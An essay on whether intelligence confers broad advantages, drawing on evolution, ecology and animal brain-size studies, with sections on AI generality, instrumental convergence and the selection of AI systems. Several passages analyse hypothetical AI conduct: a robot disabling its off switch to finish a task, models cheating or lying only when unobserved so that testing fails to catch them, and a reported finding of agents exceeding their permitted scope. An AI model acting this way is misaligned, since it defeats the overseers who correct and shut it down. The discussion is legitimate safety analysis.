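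*Homo erectus* had reached Spain, China and Indonesia by a million years ago, but the evidence Roberts and Stewart reviewed suggests that it kept to mixtures of forest and grassland. They found no reliable evidence for other researchers' claim that it also used the rainforests of Southeast Asia. They also rejected the view that Neanderthals specialized in cold northern landscapes and mammoth hunting, because Neanderthals lived in varied forests and grasslands as far south as the Mediterranean.

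The contrast depends on the lack of evidence that other hominins lived in extreme environments, and archaeologists have done little work in places such as the Gobi Desert and the Amazon. Roberts and Stewart accept that such evidence could refute their hypothesis. A single well-dated *Homo erectus* camp in a rainforest would weaken it considerably.

People outside Africa today trace most of their ancestry to a group that left about 50,000 years ago. Earlier groups had also left, but they contributed little or nothing to that ancestry. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) used statistics to test whether humans had begun to live in a wider range of conditions before the successful departure.

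They collected 479 dated records of human occupation in Africa from 120,000 to 14,000 years ago. For each place and date, they took five variables from a simulation of past climate and vegetation: the density of leaves, the yearly range of temperature, the temperatures of the wettest and the warmest quarter of the year, and the rainfall in the wettest quarter. They then fitted two models of where people lived. In the fixed-niche model,

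ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₅(*x*₅)

where *p* is the probability that a record marks an occupied site and not a random comparison point, *a* is a constant, each *x* is one of the five variables, and each *f* is a curve fitted to the data. If people avoided heavy rain, for example, the curve for rainfall would slope down at the wet end. In this model each curve stays the same for the whole period. The changing-niche model adds a term for time, *f*₀(*t*), and five terms of the form *h*(*t*, *x*), which let each curve change shape. People could then avoid heavy rain 100,000 years ago and tolerate it 50,000 years ago.

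More recent sites survive better, so a niche could appear to widen when only the record had improved. To prevent this, Hallett and colleagues randomly discarded recent records until all periods had similar numbers. They did this 100 times, drawing a new date for every record from within its margin of error and matching each record with 200 random locations from the same time. The changing-niche model was clearly better in 91 of the 100 repeats, by a criterion that penalises extra terms, and in 95 with a second climate simulation.

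The niche began to widen substantially about 70,000 years ago. People increasingly lived in forests with warmer and wetter rainy seasons, and in deserts with sparse plants and large swings in temperature. The widening peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the successful migration began, and a second expansion started about 29,000 years ago. Changes in climate alone do not explain the pattern, because the fixed-niche model, in which only the climate changes, predicted that people would have lived across most of the continent throughout.

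The 91 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because all the repeats drew on the same sites. The researchers also had only two records from tropical rainforest, so they had to combine several kinds of forest into one class. Equal numbers of records from each period don't guarantee equal coverage of each habitat. If old sites decay or stay hidden more often in forests than on savannahs, early people would seem to have avoided forests more than they did. The evidence for a wider niche is good, but a few new excavations could change the date of 70,000 years ago.

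If the result holds, one species greatly extended its range without an obvious physical change. Hallett and colleagues point to water storage, deliberate burning and a broader diet at around the same time, and argue against a sudden improvement in cognition or a single new technology. The result gives stronger support than Legg and Hutter's formula to the claim that intelligence reduces dependence on a niche.

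But the same result shows that intelligence alone was not enough to widen the human niche. *Homo sapiens* was already more than 100,000 years old when that widening began. According to the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*, Stewart thinks most major cognitive advances came even earlier, in the ancestor humans shared with Neanderthals. Andrea Manica, one of Hallett's co-authors, told The New York Times (2025) that the expansion reflected "a more connected species", in which ideas spread further. So clever individuals may have needed shared culture before they could live almost anywhere.

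### Warm blood and other broad traits

Some bodily traits are useful in many environments too. Warm-blooded animals live from the equator to the polar ice and can hunt on cold nights when a lizard can barely move. Eyes, wings and immune systems also work in many places. Comparing human intelligence only with a specialized trait, such as a guinea pig's molars, exaggerates how much it differs from bodily advantages.

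Warm-blooded animals need a lot of food, though, because they constantly burn it to keep their temperature up. A lizard can survive on a small fraction of what a mammal of the same size eats, so in a desert with plenty of sun and little food, the lizard can have the advantage.

Warm-blooded animals as a group also live in a wide range of habitats, but most individual species live in a narrower range. Polar bears and camels are both warm-blooded, but neither would survive long in the other's habitat. Polar bears evolved thick fat and camels evolved the ability to go without water, each over many generations. Human populations that moved into the Arctic could make fitted clothing within a lifetime. They did adapt genetically in some places, as people have to high altitude, but they did not have to become a new species first.

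A few single species come closer to the human range. Peregrine falcons breed on every continent except Antarctica, and brown rats live almost everywhere that people do. Rats owe much of their range to human ships and buildings, but peregrines have spread widely with fast flight and a flexible diet, and without anything like a human mind. A wide geographic range is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence.

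In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) question how wide the human range is. Humans can achieve their goals in only a tiny part of the universe. A person suddenly placed in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in the middle of the sky could do almost nothing.

People can visit the deep sea in submarines, but the air inside is much like the air on land, and the crew would die without it. Clothes, houses and submarines surround the body with a small piece of the niche it already had, without changing what it can tolerate. Beavers and termites also build their own surroundings, but in far fewer ways. Intelligence seems to give humans a general ability to do this, so the limits on where an unprotected body can live don't necessarily limit where people can go. That ability depends on materials, energy and other people's work.

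### How general is current AI?

Current AI systems have an extremely narrow niche in the ecological sense, because they need people to supply their electricity and chips. A peregrine doesn't depend on people in this way. AI systems are broad in a different sense, because they can do a wide variety of tasks while people maintain them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can rank this breadth on a single scale. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are very many goals and environments, and no natural way to list them or decide how much each should count. Someone could choose weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using humans as the standard hides this problem, since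 humans are good at learning languages but poor at arithmetic and at keeping many things in mind.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses are not combined as they usually are in people. For example, changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with critics who take such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. They point out that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of an AI system's other abilities, even if it is stronger evidence of a person's.

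Their argument against a single scale is convincing, but it doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics, 80 in law and 70 in planning a journey, and system B scores 60, 50 and 40. A ranks higher however the three scores are weighted. If B instead scores 95 in planning a journey, the ranking depends on the weights. So how often the lack of a single scale matters depends on how often two real systems each outscore the other in some area.

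They would rarely cross if a common factor ran through most abilities. In people, scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor. AI systems show something similar. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8, and its GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167. A single index is informative only to the extent that systems that do better on some benchmarks also tend to do better on others.

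The correlation between AI systems' scores on different benchmarks is weaker evidence for a shared underlying ability than it first seems. Newer systems have usually had more computing power, more data and more training on each popular kind of task, so their scores could rise together even if the abilities were largely unrelated. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. A better test would compare systems of the same age and size. Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that are easy to score on a computer, so a factor common to them may not extend to physical tasks such as repairing a boiler.

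Results from early 2026 show how uneven a single system's abilities can be. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours of a skilled person's work. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best of any leading system.

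A common factor based on METR's tasks would have badly overestimated Opus 4.6's performance on the puzzles. But the gap soon narrowed. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. This improvement suggests that a low score on an unfamiliar kind of task is a poor guide to what the next systems won't be able to do. It doesn't show whether the newer systems improved at unfamiliar tasks in general or only at tasks like these.

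GPT-6 Astra got a second score on the same day, 99.9%. For the lower score, the foundation used its standard *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. For the higher one, it used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. People also do better at long puzzles with a notebook, so the higher score is a fair measure of what the model can do with help. But the 37-point difference means that the model's success depended heavily on software people had built to suit it.

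## What changes when the advantaged side can plan toward a goal?

The engineers who wrote software to help GPT-6 Astra with its puzzles knew what they wanted before they started, whereas rodents' jaws evolved without anyone planning them. Mutations altered the jaws at random, and some changes spread because the animals that had them left more young. This search is blind because a mutation's usefulness has no effect on whether it occurs.

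Evolution produced the jaw through blind search, whereas a person who plans does the searching herself. She thinks of several actions, predicts what would follow from each, and picks the one with the best result. Blind search also produced the human brain, which people now use to search for vaccines and better bridges. The two kinds of search differ most when an improvement needs two changes and neither is useful alone.

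### Two mutations that are useful only together

Cells respond to signal molecules that fit their receptors. A new signal molecule is useless until a receptor changes to fit it, so a new signal may need a mutation in each. In tumours, too, an advantage may depend on two changes. A tumour-suppressor gene restrains cell growth, and a cell normally has two copies. According to *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, losing one copy may do nothing for a cell or even harm it, while losing both gives it an advantage over its neighbours.

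Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, modelled this problem with cancer in mind. All the cells start as type 0. A type 0 cell can mutate to type 1, and a type 1 cell to type 2, but none can mutate back. If only type 2 has an advantage, it can take over in two ways. Type 1 may first spread to the whole population by luck, after which one of its cells mutates to type 2. Or a type 1 cell may mutate while type 1 is still rare, and type 2 then takes over. Biologists call the second route *stochastic tunnelling*.

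If type 1 is exactly as fit as type 0, successful type 2 mutants arise by tunnelling at a rate of roughly

*N* × μ × √(μ*s*)

per generation, where *N* is the size of the population, μ is the chance of each mutation per individual per generation, and *s* is the advantage of having both. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, reach the same result as Iwasa's team by an argument that explains the square root.

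Suppose *N* is 100,000, μ is one in 100 million and *s* is 0.1. A new type 1 individual then appears about once in 1,000 generations. Its descendants usually die out within a few generations. The chance that they last *T* generations is about 1/*T*, and if they do, there will be about *T* of them. Over those *T* generations, the second mutation has about *T*² chances to occur in the family.

Each of those chances succeeds with probability μ*s*, or one in a billion, because the mutation has to occur and the new type 2 lineage then has to avoid dying out by bad luck. The family therefore needs about a billion chances, so it has to last about 32,000 generations. Only one family in 32,000 lasts that long, and a new family starts every 1,000 generations, so the population waits about 32 million generations.

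The formula holds under two conditions. The mutation rate must be far below 1/*N*, and here it is a thousand times lower. The population must also be much larger than 1/√(μ*s*), which is about 32,000, because in a small population type 1 can easily spread to everyone before the second mutation occurs. A population of 100,000 is only three times that threshold, so the wait of 32 million generations is approximate. Well below the threshold, the wait is about 1/μ, or 100 million generations. The wait also depends on how a model treats births and deaths. *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations* (2011) reports that tunnelling is twice as likely in one of the two standard models as in the other.

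A single mutation with the same 10% advantage would take about 10,000 generations to arise and become established in this population. When the advantage requires two mutations, the wait is some 3,000 times longer. The wait is even longer if type 1 is slightly harmful, reaching about 10 billion generations if it reduces fitness by 1%.

Still, blind search is much faster than we might guess. If both mutations had to occur in the same individual in the same generation, the wait would be about a trillion generations. Pairs also arise much faster in large populations. In a population of 10 million, the wait is a little over 300,000 generations, or less than 40 years for bacteria that divide every hour. If the advantage needed a third mutation as well, that population would wait about 18 million generations, which is far less than 100 million times as long.

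The model also leaves out sexual reproduction, which can bring together two mutations that arose in different parents and separate them again in the next generation. The formula therefore applies more directly to tumours and bacteria than to horses.

Someone who can plan toward a goal can design two parts together when neither is useful alone. A locksmith changing a lock checks the measurements of the new lock and key on paper and makes them together, so she never has to live with a lock that has no matching key. A planner can also accept a stage that is worse than the starting point, as a builder does when he takes off an old roof because he knows a new one will arrive on Tuesday.

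This only works if she can predict how the parts will behave together. With 1,000 possible changes there are about 500,000 pairs, which she could perhaps check one by one with a computer. But there are more than 10²³ ways of choosing ten, so she has to understand locks well enough to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. Chemists often can't predict how a new molecule will act in the body, so they still test many that fail. A planner who can't predict well has to rely on trial and error and loses much of her advantage over blind search.

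### What selection can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted to know which mechanisms could evolve in a realistic time and which are too complicated. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treated evolution as a limited kind of learning. In his model, an organism faces *n* conditions that can each be on or off, such as whether a cell is making a particular protein. For every combination of conditions *x* there is a best response, *f*(*x*), which is either +1 or −1. The organism's actual response is *r*(*x*), and its performance is

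Perf = Σ *f*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) × *D*(*x*)

where *D*(*x*) is how often the combination occurs. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.

In each generation, the population tries a limited number of variants of *r*, has a limited number of experiences with each, and keeps one that did well. Valiant calls a class of functions *evolvable* if this process can get close to any function in the class from any starting point, using a manageable number of variants, experiences and generations. These numbers may grow in proportion to *n*², for example, but not exponentially, as they would if they doubled with each added condition.

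Suppose the best response is to switch on a gene only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. An organism that responds to condition 2 alone scores 0. If a mutation makes it respond to condition 1 instead, it is right three times out of four and scores 0.5. If another mutation adds condition 4, it scores 1. Each mutation is a small change that improves the score, so selection can reach the best response. Valiant proved that functions that require every condition on some list are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

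He also showed that *parity functions* are not evolvable under the same assumption. A parity function depends on whether an odd or even number of certain conditions hold. A hall light with several switches works this way, because flipping any of them changes the light. Suppose a wall has 50 switches, an unknown set of them is connected to one light, and an organism benefits from guessing whether the light is on. If it relies on the wrong set, it will be right exactly half the time, even if that set is wrong by only one switch. All wrong sets therefore score 0, so selection can't favor near misses over wild guesses to narrow down the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sets.

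An electrician could solve the problem by flipping each of the 50 switches in turn and watching the light. Even if somebody else set the switches at random, she could record each setting and whether the light was on, and fifty or sixty records would almost certainly give her enough equations to work out which switches matter. She can use the details of every case, whereas selection in Valiant's model uses only each variant's overall score.

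Valiant concluded that evolution is a more restricted process than learning. In 2008, another computer scientist, Vitaly Feldman, showed that evolution in Valiant's model can reach exactly what a learner could reach if its only feedback were how closely each guess matches the target on average.

The electrician's advantage depends on good information. If there are many switches and the records of the light are wrong one time in ten, nobody knows an efficient way to solve the version with random settings. But she can flip one switch back and forth twenty times and see whether the light usually changes. Being able to act therefore improves an agent's learning as well as its results, because the agent can choose its own experiments instead of only watching.

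The parity result is a proof about an artificial case, so it is limited evidence about biology. In nature, a partly correct response is usually useful. For example, an eye that detects only shadows is better than no eye. With parity, a near miss scores 0 when all combinations of switches are equally common, but it could score above 0 if some switches were usually off. Valiant also expects evolution to work in stages, with earlier results and a lucky environment making new targets reachable. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's model with six classes of function, including parity, and describe the model as largely untested.

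The model also has no rivals that respond, and the best response stays the same while the population approaches it. Valiant left rivals out on purpose, because he thought earlier theories had concentrated on competition and neglected the question of which mechanisms can evolve at all. His results therefore suggest that a learner can find some things that selection can't, but they don't show which would win a contest.

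### Does natural selection have a goal?

Biologists often write as if natural selection had goals. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. It can be reasonable to say that a squirrel buries nuts in order to eat in winter, because the squirrel's traits mostly work together toward its survival and reproduction. Okasha is much more doubtful about treating selection as "Mother Nature", an agent who chooses the best variants.

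The forest of tall trees illustrates one reason for doubt, since someone choosing trees for the good of the forest would have kept them short. The two mutations illustrate another. A type 1 cell spreads only by luck, because being halfway to something valuable doesn't help it spread.

The belief that evolution has a direction has also misled people about machines. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that many such predictions assumed that evolution climbs toward greater perfection and that intelligent machines therefore had to be the next step.

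Even if rodents displaced multituberculates, they weren't trying to. If the multituberculates had evolved a way of opening hard seeds, no rodent would have looked for another way to get rid of them. Selection would have kept spreading whatever helped individual rodents leave more young, whether or not it hurt the multituberculates.

### Planning against an opponent

An opponent that plans can pick the weakest point in a defence. Suppose nine of a warehouse's ten doors stop 99% of break-in attempts, and the tenth stops only half. A burglar who picks a door at random succeeds 5.9% of the time. One who has watched the building goes to the tenth door and succeeds 50% of the time.

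The owner then replaces the nine good doors with ones that stop 99.9% of attempts. The random intruder's success rate falls to 5.1%, but the burglar's is still 50%. If she had instead replaced the tenth door with one as good as the original nine, both rates would have fallen to 1%. Improving the doors that are already good helps a little against random attempts, but it doesn't stop a burglar who can find the worst one.

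The burglar can also change course. If he finds that the owner has replaced the tenth door, he may come through the roof, copy a driver's key or get a job as the night guard. Past break-ins are therefore a poor guide to future ones, because he will avoid whatever the owner fixed in response to them. A list of ten doors may also leave out other ways in.

Selection can also find weak points. When a patient takes an antibiotic, resistant bacteria multiply while the others die. But this process requires a great many bacteria to die, and it can't favour resistance to a drug until bacteria encounter it. A planner can look for gaps in a defence before the defender has finished building it, and can test most of its ideas without losing anything. It can then devise a new method within its own lifetime, as the Yanomamö hunters did with the armadillo.

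The other side can also deter, deceive or bargain with an opponent that plans. A burglar may leave a warehouse alone because he sees an alarm or a fake camera, or because someone pays him to stay away. The brachiopods had no such options against the hot Triassic sea. People who face an AI system with goals can in principle deter it or bargain with it, but only if they know roughly what its goals are and it treats their threats and offers as credible.

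### Horns

All of this assumes that the planner has some reason to work against people. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Zador and the computer scientist LeCun say they think the argument fails at this point. They call intelligence a powerful adaptation, like horns, sharp claws or flight, but write that it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else.

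Zador and LeCun argue that in animals the urge to dominate came from natural selection, which built an instinct for survival into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems didn't go through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. In Zador and LeCun's view, people connect intelligence with dominance because they descend from violent primates among whom clever individuals gained status. Descendants of elephants or orangutans might not have made that connection. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun take this as a sign that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

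A clever system need not enjoy power, and the elephants are a fair example. But elephants that fight for rank are competing with other elephants, whereas the gorilla problem is about what one species does to another. Humans came to control the fate of gorillas by clearing the forest they lived in for farmland, not out of an urge to outrank them. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat can likewise wipe out the local frogs without having any feelings about them.

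The comparison with horns also fails under Zador and LeCun's own definition of intelligence as an ability to pursue goals, because a stag's horns don't pursue anything. We therefore have to ask what a capable planner would do to reach an ordinary goal somebody gave it.

### Fetching coffee

Several writers, including Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, argue that very different goals call for some of the same means, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Money and computing power help with nearly any goal, and so does staying switched on. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* includes Russell's line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich quote Omohundro's prediction that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people deliberately build them otherwise.

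Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its chance of success falls to 85.5%. Disabling the switch first would bring that back to 95%. If the robot compares these probabilities, it will disable the switch, even though it has no instinct for survival and no interest in power.

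This result depends on the risk of being switched off and on how much disabling the switch hurts the robot's chance of success. Suppose disabling the switch takes time, so a robot that does it succeeds only 90% of the time. The robot will still disable the switch if the risk of being switched off is 10%. But if the risk is 1%, leaving the switch alone gives a 94% chance of success, and the robot has no reason to touch it. For short errands under light supervision, there may be little to gain from resisting people. Over long projects, however, the risk accumulates. If a robot has to run a café for 100 days and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will turn it off permanently, it has only a 37% chance of finishing.

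Omohundro makes an exception for systems that people deliberately build otherwise. The robot's designer could, for example, have it count an obedient shutdown as a success. But if it values a shutdown more than its chance of delivering the coffee, it may spill the coffee on purpose so that somebody turns it off. If it values a shutdown less, it still has some reason to protect the switch. Designers can try other approaches, such as training a system to leave its switch alone whatever the consequences, but then they have to make sure the training holds in situations they didn't think of.

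The argument also assumes that the system represents the fact that it can be switched off, and compares futures in which it is on with futures in which it is off. A chess program does neither. It selects moves that help it win, but it has no model of itself as a program that someone could close. In the May 2026 Quillette article, Boudry objects that instrumental convergence depends on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled." That is a fair description, since a system could predict the results of its actions very well without choosing its actions by those results alone. But developers are trying to build agents that complete long tasks on their own, and such agents have to choose actions by their results to a considerable extent.

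METR concluded in August 2026 that AI agents that had exceeded their permitted scope seemed motivated mainly by finding out how their work was scored. This looks more like pursuing a means to an end than an urge to dominate, although an agent's motives are hard to determine from the record of what it did and wrote.

### Breeding selfish machines

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures, would also give AI systems selfish drives. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some must leave more copies than others, and the copies must resemble the originals. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems and base new ones on those that did well.

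He thinks competition will drive this process. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will choose the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions. He expects those agents to be deceptive, to seek power and to have weak moral limits. If he is right, Zador and LeCun are wrong to say that AI avoids natural selection, and a selfish system could appear without anyone wanting one.

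Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders decide which dogs mate, and they have made many breeds gentle and obedient by not breeding from animals that bite. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when no one is selecting. GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build and release, not from GPT-4 copying itself in the wild.

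This is a strong reply, and they are careful not to overstate it. They call a system domesticated if people control its reproduction, and such a system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition has to make technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the company's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But early farmers didn't know about genes either, and they still bred useful crops, although some potato varieties unexpectedly turned poisonous.

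The comparison with airlines is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Passengers worry about crashes because they are on the plane. A company whose sales agent misleads the public may be satisfied with the agent, and its competitors may feel they have to buy the same one. Governments would then have to supply the pressure that customers don't, as they did with nuclear power.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Suppose 20 of 100 versions of a model cheat when they think nobody is checking, and a test catches 15 of them. Five of the 85 versions that pass still cheat, so the rate has fallen from 20% to about 6%. But if the developer bases the next 100 versions on these 85, the same test may catch almost none of the remaining cheats, because they come from versions that passed it.

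Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that an AI system might understand how people select it and hide its real motives. They answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This works against Hendrycks, but a system can have something to hide without a selfish drive. If its goal is to increase a company's sales, and it expects its developer to retrain it for lying to customers, it has a reason to limit its lying to times when the developer isn't watching. This is instrumental convergence again, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave out of their paper. They give good reasons to doubt that selection will make AI selfish, but those reasons aren't enough to support Zador and LeCun, because a planner could resist people without any selfish instinct.

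Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Such systems would have gone feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. Blind selection could then favour the systems best at surviving and resisting removal. But very capable systems might design their own successors, and selection would then no longer be blind.

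Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since made a similar distinction in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that AI able to evolve could be dangerous long before it is as intelligent as people. A computer virus, for example, can be hard to get rid of without being intelligent. Boudry thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest.

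Researchers could look for signs of whether a drive evolved or came from planning. An evolved drive tends to persist even when it is useless, as when a well-fed cat stalks a piece of string. A robot that protects its off switch only so that it can deliver coffee has no reason to protect it after the delivery. Testers could tell a system that they were about to shut it down, sometimes during a task and sometimes after it had finished. Resistance only during the task would point to planning, while resistance in both cases would suggest a more general drive or a goal that the testers didn't know about.

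## Has greater intelligence helped animals other than humans?

Cleverer animals have often coped better with unfamiliar conditions, but the benefit seems modest and may come with slower breeding, smaller guts or shorter lives. If intelligence differs in kind from a strong jaw or a fast metabolism, we might expect to see some sign of that difference in other clever animals. Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice can't show this because the two species have little reason to compete. Better evidence comes from animals that people released in new countries, large mammals that met human hunters, and experiments in which researchers bred animals for learning ability or larger brains.

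### Animals released in new places

An animal released far from home has to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. If intelligence is useful in many environments, more intelligent species should be more likely to settle there.

In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) tested whether mammals with larger brains are more likely to establish themselves in new places. They used data on just under 450 releases of 66 species, and counted a release as a success if it led to a lasting population. About 77% of the releases succeeded.

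They used brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Heavier mammals have heavier brains, so they compared each species' brain with the size expected for its weight, using a separate trend for each order, such as the rodents or the carnivores. If a typical deer of a certain weight had a 200-gram brain, for example, a deer of the same weight with a 220-gram brain would be 10% above expectation. Their final model had the form

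ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + 1.94*B* + …

where *p* is the probability that a release succeeds, *a* is a constant, and *B* is the logarithm of the species' brain mass minus the logarithm of the expected mass. The remaining terms allow for the number of animals released, the number of habitats the species uses, the region, and how closely the species are related.

Suppose two species are alike except that one has a brain 20% larger. If the smaller-brained species has a 77% chance of settling, the other has an 80% chance if *B* uses base-ten logarithms, or 83% if it uses natural ones. The coefficient for brain size is also uncertain, with plausible values from about 0.7 to 3.2. The number of animals released predicted settling better than brain size did.

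Members of the same team had found the pattern in birds in 2005, using 645 releases of 195 species. They also measured intelligence more directly, by how often people had reported each kind of bird feeding in a new way. Larger-brained birds innovated more, and this seemed to be why they settled more often.

The evidence from other groups is mixed. *Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles, reports that successful invaders had larger brains in six of seven regions. But Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species that found no effect of brain size. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* also found no effect among parrots in the United States, although it describes its own model as cursory. Parrots all have large brains for birds, so a comparison among them includes less variation in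 brain size.

Birds that reached oceanic islands without human help did not come from larger-brained lineages, according to *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*. Small-brained pigeons and rails colonised islands often, as did large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but they seem to have evolved them after arriving. These findings are some evidence against the idea that clever birds settle more easily, because lineages that settle easily should be common among the colonists unless they are worse at reaching islands.

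The releases are reasonable evidence that intelligence makes birds and mammals somewhat less dependent on a particular niche, but they aren't evidence that it gives one species power over another, since deer that settle on an island haven't necessarily displaced anything.

### Large mammals that met human hunters

Many of the largest land mammals died out over the past 115,000 years, probably because of human hunting, climate change or both. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022), Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues compared 50 species that went extinct before about 1500 with 291 living species. Brains rarely fossilise, so they estimated brain size from the space inside each skull.

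Living mammal species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species of the same body weight. The gap fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between orders, and to 14% when they used a full family tree. Most of the 83% therefore reflects which branches of the tree survived. Giant sloths and giant relatives of armadillos had small brains and all died out, but they also shared many other traits, so they don't count as dozens of independent cases. The 14% gap is the best guide to what brain size itself might have contributed.

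Dembitzer and colleagues also tried to predict which species had died out. Body size was the most important factor, but adding brain size clearly improved the predictions, even after penalizing the model for the extra variable. Among mammals of similar weight, those with larger brains were more likely to survive.

Geography is a possible confounder. The orders with the smallest brains lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters, so animals there with larger brains might have died out just as quickly. Dembitzer and colleagues propose that small brains and inexperience together contributed to the extinctions, but their models included body size, brain size and relatedness but not continent.

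A fair test of whether intelligence helps would compare species that differ in intelligence but want the same things. Dingoes and their marsupial competitors come closer to this than chimpanzees and mice do. Some researchers think that newly arrived dingoes outcompeted thylacines (striped, dog-like marsupials) and Tasmanian devils on the Australian mainland, partly because dingoes had larger brains. But dingoes also hunt in groups and differ from marsupials in many other ways, so this single case can't isolate the effect of brains.

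In 2016, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about large brains after studying the current extinction risk of 474 mammal species. They used path analysis, which separates the direct link between two things from links that run through a third. For example, a bigger car engine might make accidents more likely indirectly, by encouraging speeding, without making the car any harder to control.

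One study found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk across mammals as a whole. But large-brained mammals had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, all of which made them more vulnerable. In primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful brain could endanger a species. Suppose 20 of every 100 adults die each year and 25 young grow up to replace them, so the population grows by 5% a year. A larger brain reduces the deaths to 15, but it also slows breeding, so only 17 young reach adulthood and growth falls to 2%. If hunters then kill another 3 of every 100 adults each year, the smaller-brained population still grows, while the larger-brained one shrinks even though fewer of its adults die.

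The two results might both be right if the threats have changed. Learning can help an animal avoid people with spears but not the loss of its forest, so a large brain could have helped more in the past than it does now. However, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues took the type of threat into account and still found no direct effect of brain size, which counts against this explanation. Dembitzer and colleagues considered whether slow breeding had outweighed the benefit of a large brain and concluded that it had not, since large-brained species survived.

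### The price of learning

Comparisons between species don't control for the many other ways species differ. Experimenters can avoid most of these differences by breeding animals of one species to learn better and seeing what else changes.

In Mery and Kawecki (2002), *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, female flies chose between two fruit-flavoured jellies on which to lay eggs. One contained quinine, which tastes bitter. Hours later, the flies chose again between the same flavours without quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour to avoid therefore left more offspring. After about 15 generations, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter.

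Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then found that the larvae of these flies competed less well for scarce food than larvae from unselected populations. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they ever had anything to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability had a further disadvantage, and found that flies laid fewer eggs when they were repeatedly forced to learn.

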